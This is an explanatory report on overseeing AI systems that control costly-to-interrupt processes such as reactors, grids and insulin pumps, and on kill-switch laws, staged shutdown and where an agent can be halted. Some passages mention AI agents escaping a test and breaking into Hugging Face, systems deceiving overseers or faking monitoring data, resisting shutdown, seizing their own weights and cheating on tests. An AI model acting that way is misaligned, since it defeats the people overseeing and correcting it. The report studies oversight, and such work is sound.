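# Overseeing AI systems that are costly to interrupt

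## What happens when an AI system that runs a process is stopped

Some AI systems help run physical processes that continue even if the AI stops, such as those in power grids, chemical plants, insulin pumps and hospital wards. People who oversee an AI system generally want to be able to switch it off in case it has a fault, an attacker has tampered with it, or it is doing something its operators never intended. But even if nothing is wrong with the AI, a process that loses its controller can overheat, black out a city or leave a patient without medicine.

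An interruption is any pause, shutdown, withdrawal or loss of an AI system while a process is using it. The interruption cost is the harm that the stop itself does, apart from any harm it prevents. There are four main approaches to overseeing systems with a high interruption cost. The first is to guarantee an immediate stop despite that cost. The second is to stop in stages, removing the AI's powers one at a time. The third is to keep the process able to run without the AI, so that a stop does little harm. The fourth is to keep the AI out of the control path and monitor it without disturbing the process. Which approach suits a process depends a good deal on what happens to that process when its controller stops.

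### The control loop

Automated processes run on control loops. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Some loops repeat every few minutes and others thousands of times a second. The most common controller is a short formula known as PID, which computes the correction from the current error (the gap between the measurement and the target), its running total and its rate of change. PI control leaves out the rate of change.

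AI can take over some or all of the controller's part of this loop. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) reads the temperatures of a stirred-tank reactor and outputs a valve opening between 0 and 1. The reward falls when the valve opens wider and when the concentration of the reactant strays from its target. After training, the learned formula calculates the opening the valve should have at the current temperatures, and an ordinary PI controller moves the valve to that opening. Removing the learned formula would leave the PI controller in place but without a target opening.

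When an AI system only advises, a person decides whether to act on its output. An AI system is in the loop when its output changes the process directly, without a person approving each action. ("Human in the loop" describes the opposite arrangement.) ENEOS Materials has tried both at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators of a distillation column there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the AI's vendor, Yokogawa, describes the change. Engineers trained a controller on a simulator of the column. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that, the engineers let the controller set the valves itself.

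Before that last step, an interruption would have left the operators without a suggestion. After it, the valves get no new commands when the system is interrupted, and what they do next depends on choices an engineer made in advance. A valve may hold its last position, a spring may push it open or shut, or a conventional controller may take over.

Something also has to detect that the system has stopped. Industrial computers commonly rely on a watchdog, which IEC (2003) defines in IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for process plants. The software has to reset an external timer at regular intervals. If the resets stop, a switch that doesn't depend on the software acts, for instance by cutting power to a group of outputs. A watchdog therefore detects a controller that has crashed, but not one that sends wrong numbers while still resetting the timer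 on schedule.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

In one example, a heat-releasing reaction runs continuously in a tank cooled by water flowing through a jacket around it. If the controller of the water valve stops sending signals and the valve stays where it was, nothing visible happens for the first seconds, because tonnes of liquid change temperature slowly. But the first disturbance, such as a richer feed or warmer cooling water, goes uncorrected, and the temperature climbs over the next minutes. The rise speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's rate doubles with every 10°C, while the heat the jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the jacket, so past some point the cooling cannot catch up. Pressure rises with temperature until a relief valve opens or an independent safety system shuts off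 the feed and turns the cooling to full. Even then, the reactant already in the tank goes on reacting. Some hours later the reactor is cold and harmless, but product may have set solid in the pipes, and a restart may take days.

On a power grid, generation has to match consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America). A central controller reads the frequency and sends power stations new output targets every few seconds. If the controller stops, simpler mechanisms limit the change in frequency for the first few seconds. The spinning mass of the generators resists the change, and a governor on each turbine lets in more steam or water as the turbine slows. Governors halt the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal, so over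 the following minutes the error persists, flows between regions drift off schedule, and control-room staff start phoning power stations with instructions. Over hours, demand changes substantially and the reserves that covered the first gap run down. If a large power station then fails, relays may disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid. In the worst case the grid collapses, and recovery is slow, partly because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

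An automated insulin pump works slowly enough that an interruption of seconds makes no difference. A sensor under the skin reads glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and the pump delivers it. If only the algorithm stops, pumps typically return within minutes to a preset hourly rate, which covers the body's basic needs but does not adjust for meals or exercise. If the pump itself stops, insulin already under the skin keeps working for a few hours. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin themselves, so once that supply runs out they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Too much insulin causes harm faster, by lowering blood sugar too far. Halting delivery is therefore the right response to an overdose, but a poor one to an ordinary software crash.

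So when a controller stops sending commands, the result is a cold tank in one case and a blackout or a medical emergency in the others. The harm also depends heavily on what has stopped, because people can usually survive for a good while without the algorithm but not without the pump or the grid.

### What counts as a safe stop

The IEC defines a safe state, somewhat circularly, as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". A note to the definition adds that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that in some situations a safe state exists only while something controls the process continuously, for a short time or indefinitely. Unlike a cold reactor, which is safe unattended, a power grid is safe only while something keeps it balanced. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that laws requiring a stop rarely specify what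 counts as a safe state.

Engineers can use fail-safe equipment when a harmless "off" state exists. This equipment goes to that state by itself when a part or the power supply fails, like a cooling valve that a spring pushes open. When there is no such state, they need fail-operational equipment, which keeps working after a failure, usually because a second unit can take over. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, illustrates the difference with a big spinning motor, whose safe state is normally standstill but not when the motor is on an airplane in flight.

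IEC distinguishes safety functions that act on demand, when something else has already failed, from continuous-mode functions, whose own failure creates a hazard unless somebody acts. Process-safety engineers have mostly been able to work with the first kind, which is easier. IEC describes continuous-mode safety control systems as rare in the process industries and treats each as a special case that needs its own design and further analysis. An AI system helping to run a process that cannot be stopped without harm is in much the same position as a continuous-mode function, whether or not anyone has classified it as a safety function.

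The time available to act is called the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices quotes a stricter definition from the general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, in which the period ends earlier, when the protective action has to be complete. A timeline in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time at the trip point, the reading at which the safety system reacts. Only the time after that point is usable. If a vessel would reach its design limit ten minutes after a failure, and the pressure takes seven minutes to reach the trip point, three minutes remain for the logic to run, the valves to move and the pressure to stop rising. When an AI controller is being removed,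 the handover to its replacement also has to fit into the remaining time.

A false stop is a shutdown when nothing was wrong. Engineers call it a spurious trip, and the IEC gives "spurious trip failure" as another name for a "safe failure", one that cannot leave the protective system in a hazardous condition or unable to act. The word "safe" is accurate for the protective equipment and roughly accurate for a reactor, where a false stop only means lost production and a restart. But it is misleading for a grid, where an unnecessary disconnection is already the harm that the protection was there to prevent.

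There is also the manner of stopping. In the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1, IEC (2016) distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the machine's actuators at once. The stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and removes it afterwards.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

In a category 2 stop, a robot arm stays on its programmed path as it comes to rest and its drives stay powered, according to *Stop Categories*, a page by the manufacturer Universal Robots. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. IEC allows an exception where cutting the power would create additional risks. The machine may then stop under control and stay powered, provided that something monitors the standstill and cuts the power if the standstill fails. Under a separate provision,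 a radio-controlled machine must stop automatically if it loses the link for longer than a set time, but it may first need to move to a predetermined state so that stopping does not cause a hazard.

These categories apply only partly to AI, because they concern the power that moves a machine, and an operator who disconnects an AI controller often wants the process to continue. Cutting off the AI's commands without warning resembles category 0. Having the AI bring the process to a steady condition before it is disconnected resembles category 1, and leaving the AI running with its outputs blocked resembles category 2. In the category 1 version, the overseer relies for a few more minutes on the system that prompted the stop, a problem that does not arise with a machine's brakes.

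### Where AI sits in these systems now

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts AI uses by the levels of the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into layers, from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

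| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of training data and of signs that something deviates |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early detection of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
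| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and data archives | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data for threats |

Nearly all the AI uses in the right-hand column are advisory. AI is close to the actuators only at level 1, where CISA has small predictive models in mind. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data that may have come out of the plant. The agencies want to keep roughly this arrangement. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays, and warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They also advise that every AI-enabled process have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation, and consider it almost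 certain that language models should not make safety decisions for OT. The table gives examples of "established and potential" uses, so it is not a survey of current practice, and it omits some things that plants already do.

The ENEOS column is one of them. Its AI sets valves through the plant's distributed control system, which belongs to level 2, where the agencies list only fault detection. The AI first ran the column alone for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems traceable to the model, and that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. All of this comes from the vendor and its customer, and the saving might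 be smaller in comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller. Still, after four years of use in a working chemical plant, the system is well past the demonstration stage.

Interrupting the system also causes little disruption. Operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional operation, which uses more steam and requires a valve adjustment every 15 minutes. ENEOS's choice of task is part of the reason. Control Global reports that the company looked for a task that still needed frequent human action and left alone the PID loops that worked. The plant's alarms and automatic interlocks stayed active, and fixed rules limited what the AI could do.

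In another case, stopping the AI would have improved the process. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 days in simulation and three days on the real system. The learned controller kept the energy storage constantly active, often switching it between charging and discharging, and left the second combined heat and power unit idle. On the real system, it deviated much further from the required supply than the rule-based controller did. Three days is a short trial, and nobody at the site had yet come to depend on the AI.

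A tokamak is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. A vertically stretched plasma drifts up or down into the wall unless something keeps correcting its position. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a learned controller that removed an initial offset within about 10 to 19 milliseconds on four simulated versions of the machine, although it was trained on only one of them. Tests on the device itself followed. No person can approve corrections at that speed or take over by hand if they stop, so any replacement for such a controller has to be automatic and already running.

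### When a stop is worth its cost

Overseers rarely know for certain that an AI system is faulty. Their alarm may be wrong, and stopping the system has a cost whether or not it is faulty. A simple rule is to stop the system when p × L exceeds C, where p is the probability that it is faulty, L is the loss from letting a faulty system continue, and C is the interruption cost. Since p × L is the expected loss from continuing, stopping is worthwhile when p is above C/L. The rule and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

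Suppose that at any given check the AI has a 0.1% probability of being faulty, and that the alarm catches 90% of faults but also sounds in 1% of checks on a healthy system. In 100,000 checks, the alarm catches 90 of the 100 faults and sounds falsely in 999 of the 99,900 checks on a healthy system. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, so p, the probability that the AI is faulty, is about 8.3% after an alarm. That is about 80 times higher than before the alarm, but the alarm is still probably false. This is why CISA asks operators to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

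Suppose L, the loss from a missed fault, is $10 million. If a stop costs $2 million, the threshold is 20%, so an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being real doesn't justify stopping. If a stop costs $200,000, the threshold is 2% and the operator should stop. A tally over many alarms gives the same answer. Operators who always stop will make about 12 stops for each real fault they catch. Those stops cost $2.4 million in total at $200,000 each and $24 million at $2 million each, so only the cheaper stops cost less than the $10 million loss they avoid.

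The plant with the expensive stop has three options. It could improve the alarm, but the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 1% to below about 0.36% before a single alarm was enough to justify a stop. It could wait for a second alarm. If the two alarms were independent and equally accurate, p after both would be about 89%, but monitors that read the same sensors tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check uses up process safety time. Or it could reduce C, for instance with a backup controller, until the existing alarm is enough.

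The rule also assumes that a stop prevents all of L. If the stop comes late and prevents only half of the loss, the thresholds double. C depends on the time of day, since losing a grid controller during the evening peak is worse than losing it at night. L is often the least certain of the three numbers. If a faulty system could do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for the $2 million stop drops to 0.2%, and the alarm that was too weak earlier is now more than strong enough to justify stopping. Two people who agree about the alarm and the cost of stopping can still disagree about whether to stop, because they imagine different worst cases.

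## The case for an immediate stop that overrides everything else

People who worry mainly about catastrophes tend to favor a stop that works at once and that nobody can overrule. They model it on the red emergency button on factory machines. ISO 13850, the international standard for these buttons, calls for a stop "initiated by a single human action" that "shall override all other functions", in the wording Perez quotes. The person who presses the button needs no permission and gives no reasons, and the machine stays off until someone deliberately resets it. An equivalent stop for an AI system would take effect whatever the system was doing, and any argument about whether it was justified would come afterwards.

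### The escalator button

The simplest stop that Perez examines is the button at the foot of an escalator. It fails in two ways, even though the danger is easy to see, anyone may press the button, and pressing it generally makes riders safer.

An emergency stop button can fail because nobody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly tugged at him and walked on, but none reached for the marked stop button. A transit worker finally shut the escalator off at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about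 two minutes. Two incidents are too few to credit the campaign, but they show how much a stop button depends on the people nearby.

The other failure is that someone presses the button for no good reason. An emergency stop on an escalator is abrupt and can injure riders, so operators use a slower "glide stop" for routine halts. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its buttons because it expected pranksters to use them to make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider by catching their clothing. London's byelaws impose a fine on anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

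Boston and Washington both accepted more false stops in exchange for fewer missed stops. Advocates of an immediate stop want the same tradeoff for AI.

### Stop first, argue later

The rule of stopping when p exceeds C/L weighs a needless stop and a missed fault on the same scale. The case for an overriding stop begins with the fact that a needless stop can be reversed but a catastrophe can't. If engineers examine the stopped system and find it healthy, they can switch it back on. Stopping leaves open the choice between running the system and keeping it off, so an overseer who is unsure should stop.

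Taken far enough, this reasoning is also an argument against running the system at all. The alarm in the earlier example catches 90% of faults, and while it is silent, the probability of a fault at any given check is about 0.01%. If a stop costs $2 million, that probability justifies stopping once the possible loss passes about $20 billion. A better stop button is of little use to someone who expects losses on that scale, because by their own figures the AI shouldn't be running.

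The argument also holds only if the damage from a false stop can be repaired. That is roughly true of a chemical reactor but much less so of a power grid or a hospital ward, where the people harmed may not recover.

A stop that someone has to negotiate also tends to come late. Perez notes that in the United States, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California guaranteed the operator in charge of a refinery unit the authority to shut it down. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants limits on advanced AI, applies the same thinking to AI companies. A developer who notices something badly wrong with another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them.

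Governments are not obviously quicker. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if the US government decided tomorrow to cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. They find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that if private firms refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. They add that a capable system could cause delay by deceiving or persuading the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data. On this view, requiring more people to agree to a stop gives the system more people to deceive or persuade.

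Removing the need for permission doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, though. Pilots have to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, and they don't need anyone's consent. Yet Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable approaches. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. The equivalent for AI would be a stop that triggers automatically, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

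Supporters also expect a guaranteed stop to change how people design systems. If a stop can come at any moment and no appeal will delay it, an operator has a strong reason to keep a fallback ready. ControlAI proposes regular drills to make sure that the shutdown system will work in an emergency, for instance a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. The proposal was meant for large general-purpose models, but for a physical process the same drill would also test the fallback. An insulin pump would miss about one glucose reading. The operators at ENEOS might have to adjust a valve by hand. A fusion plasma would hit the wall almost immediately, so its designers would need an automatic fallback before the first drill. A five-minute drill would not reveal problems that take hours to develop, such as a grid's reserves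 running down. The expected change in design is also a prediction about incentives, and designers could respond by lobbying for an exemption instead.

### Laws that already require a stop

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

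Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure. Providers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) places a separate duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. Authorities can order a system off the market, but they have no power over the stop button. The deployer is also poorly placed to judge the risk, because the provider writes the instructions and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks the instructions don't cover.

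Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The law firm VdA gives the date for AI built into products or serving as their safety components as August 2, 2028. A grid operator therefore has until December 2027, and the maker of an AI-driven insulin pump has until August 2028.

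South Korean law has provided for an emergency shutdown since 2020. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the function, so an agency could order a company to activate a shutdown it never built. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system, though it provides for funding research into how the emergency shutdown could work.

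Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibilities more completely than the other national laws Perez reviewed. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. If a system was already running before the law took effect, the authorities can act earlier, once they determine that it risks causing serious harm.

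Perez also checked how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using about 1,400 incidents from a public database that two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. A stop had been possible but absent in 632 cases, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. However, the database collects things that went wrong, so it will miss many quiet, successful stops, and the legal share depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop, which favors a duty to build those means in.

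### The American bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of certain large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a training run, the model and every derivative under their control, and to state in advance the conditions for doing so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Two years later he issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to this order as one of several recent proposals.

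In the U.S. House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

The July 13 draft of the Act covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, priced at cloud rates. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. CISA would update these definitions annually. The current definitions exclude most controllers in power stations and chemical plants. The controller at ENEOS, which runs a single distillation column, falls far below the thresholds. The Act would affect a utility mainly if the utility had built something on one of the largest models, and then only as a customer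 of a company that had received an order.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

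- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

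The procedure resembles the factory button in that a company must comply first and can object afterward. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which CISA then verifies. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in effect meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's AI revenue in 25 days.

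The Act is slower in one respect than its supporters' arguments suggest. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, not when there is only a credible risk of one. Concealment or resistance to shutdown counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt, but a dangerous mistake that an AI makes openly might not count until the damage passes $100 million.

When Perez reviewed the bill in early October 2026, it was with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, and Moran was its only cosponsor. Congress has not enacted it.

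### What the bills do about critical infrastructure

Both American bills recognize that a shutdown can do harm, but they address that risk at different stages. SB 1047 required the developer to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it carried out a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider that risk earlier, when the department writes its rules on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version.

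The Act's part on emergency orders repeats none of this. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That test covers how dangerous the AI is, but not what happens to the people relying on it. Only the company that received the order can petition against it, so a hospital whose systems depended on the model would get only a notice, and only if practicable.

SB 1047 had the opposite weakness. Its duty applied at the right moment, but to a developer that might have known little about what its customers had connected to the model. Neither bill required anyone to ask a grid operator what a stop would do.

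Under an amendment that British MPs have proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems in one, as a last resort during an AI emergency. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the financial technology publication A-Team Insight, reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026.

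### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers asking for kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who can activate one, what it shuts off, and when that is justified. The bills do answer all three questions, so the question is how good those answers are.

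The escalator is a poor guide to who should be able to stop an AI system. Anyone standing beside an escalator may press its button, but an AI button that anyone could press would be open to the whole internet. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Somebody therefore has to hold the authority, and under the Kill Switch Act it would be a member of the president's cabinet. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls this "the catch", since the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Whoever holds it could also threaten a company with the shutdown of its main product.

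Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power, with fewer rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his larger point that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Announcing his bill, Lieu called it imperative that the government have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Listed triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court are an improvement on an export-control letter, but they do less for a company that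 has to obey first and may wait a week for an answer.

Deciding what to shut off is harder, because a modern AI service rarely runs in one place. It may have copies in several regions, and software that automatically moves work to another site when one fails, so that it can survive losing a data center. A-Team Insight points out that shutting down one data center might therefore only slow the service, while tasks already in the queue carry on. The same building may also house trading systems, payment settlement and other customers' work, all of which would stop. Cutting the building's electricity may not work either, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that Colgan and colleagues examined.

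Colgan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case that the Kill Switch Act would handle badly. A mid-sized firm licenses a large model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the firm false logs. The firm has some control over the agent but would probably earn too little from AI for the Act to cover it. An order would instead go to the company that built the original model, which has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

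A-Team Insight accepts that emergency powers could work on a workload concentrated in one country, by disabling its servers, storage or network. So the problem of many sites limits which systems a stop can reach, but some dangerous systems are still within reach. Feldgoise and colleagues add that a stop can be narrow or broad at every level, from a single chip to a whole data center, and that a broader, more disruptive one may be justified if the incident is bad enough. But whoever gives the order must first know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the break-in without knowing its source, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. A government order to OpenAI during those days would have required information that OpenAI itself did not have.

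A-Team Insight writes that to isolate one dangerous workload, firms need inventories of their AI systems, maps of what depends on what, and tested plans. Without those, they may have to choose between leaving the system running and switching off much more than the system. Few firms will do this work for its own sake, so supporters could fairly argue that a legal duty to be able to stop would give them a reason.

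The Act's first three triggers for an order are fairly specific, but the fourth, an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended, is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that cheats on a test to get a better score, which is common and mostly harmless. The main protection against overuse is the requirement that an order be proportionate, and the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it is. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), reprinted by the University of Florida, traces the whole effort to scenarios inspired by science fiction.

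Supporters can answer most of these complaints the way transit authorities answer complaints about pranksters. They can argue that the stop button should be easy to press, and that some mistakes should be accepted and corrected afterwards. That seems reasonable for a chatbot or a coding tool, because a week-long outage is expensive but temporary.

For an AI that helps run a grid or a hospital, a petition decided within a week would come long after the damage from a stop. Supporters reply that if stopping an AI would black out a city, the city already depends on something that could fail tomorrow from an ordinary software fault, and its operators should fix that whether or not anyone passes a law. They would be right about the fix, but it takes time to build, and a stop order that arrived before it was ready would still cause the blackout.

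## The case for stopping in stages

Operators can also take control away from an AI system piece by piece while something else takes over its work. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, makes the fullest argument for this approach. He treats a stop as a planned sequence shared among several parties, each controlling a different part of the system. Rules set in advance determine who may act, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. Perez takes his model from industries where an abrupt stop is dangerous or affects more than one machine, rather than from machines like escalators, where a single stop button may be enough.

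### Shutting down a plant in the right order

To shut down a heat-releasing reactor, operators usually stop the feed of reactant first. They leave the cooling water and the stirrer running because the reactant already in the tank keeps giving off heat. Once the reaction has died away and the contents have cooled, they lower the pressure, drain the tank, and finally turn off the pumps and stirrer. Cutting the power to everything at once stops the cooling while the tank is still full of reactant. The temperature then climbs, and a relief valve may vent the contents, causing the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

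Engineers therefore write the shutdown sequence in advance and build much of it into the equipment. If operators don't respond adequately to an alarm, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as backup. In the United States, federal rules also assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and a court that closes a workplace because of an imminent danger can't exclude the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

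On a railway, it also matters where the train stops. On a modern British train, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver can then stop at once or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The weak point is communication with passengers. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. Nobody had told them that it had worked as designed, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

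### Keeping a stopped system stopped

On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, he set seven hand brakes, two fewer than the company's minimum, and left the lead locomotive running, which kept air flowing to its brakes. The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and required him to test this. He ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so it wrongly indicated that the hand brakes were enough. The Board concluded that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes and possibly 26.

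Shortly before midnight the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That put out the fire but also stopped the air supply. The railway employee at the scene was a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives.

The Board's full *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* shows how slowly the danger grew. The engine stopped at 11:58 p.m., and seven minutes later the pressure in the brake pipe began to fall by about 1 pound per square inch per minute. The cars had automatic brakes that respond to a drop in pressure, but this leak was too gradual to trigger them. At 12:58 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

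Securing the train better would have taken about eight more minutes and might have prevented the accident. In the Board's later trials, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took about nine minutes, and setting 18 took about 17. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2013) had already reported on a somewhat similar case, in which an iron-ore train in northern Quebec began to move an hour after its engineer had stopped it and set the hand brakes.

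Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. The same problem can arise when an AI controller has been holding something steady without anyone noticing. If an operator tests a backup while the AI is still supplying it with forecasts, the test, like the brake test at Nantes, doesn't show whether the backup works alone.

### Six places to stop an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. A model that "sends an email" only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Perez draws a practical conclusion from this. Whatever the model produces, its overseers can stop the program by conventional means, such as canceling its passwords or cutting its connection. The difficulty is that the parts run in different places and under different owners. He identifies six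 sites where someone can interrupt an agent:

| Site | What a halt achieves | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, or find another tool or route | The deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program stops | Tool calls already sent; the program can start again elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
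| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The program, with tool calls already issued | The model's provider |
| The processors | No computing power for those denied access | Processors already sold, since export controls cover only their acquisition | A chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | The equipment goes off | Effects already produced elsewhere; the records may be damaged | A utility or data center |

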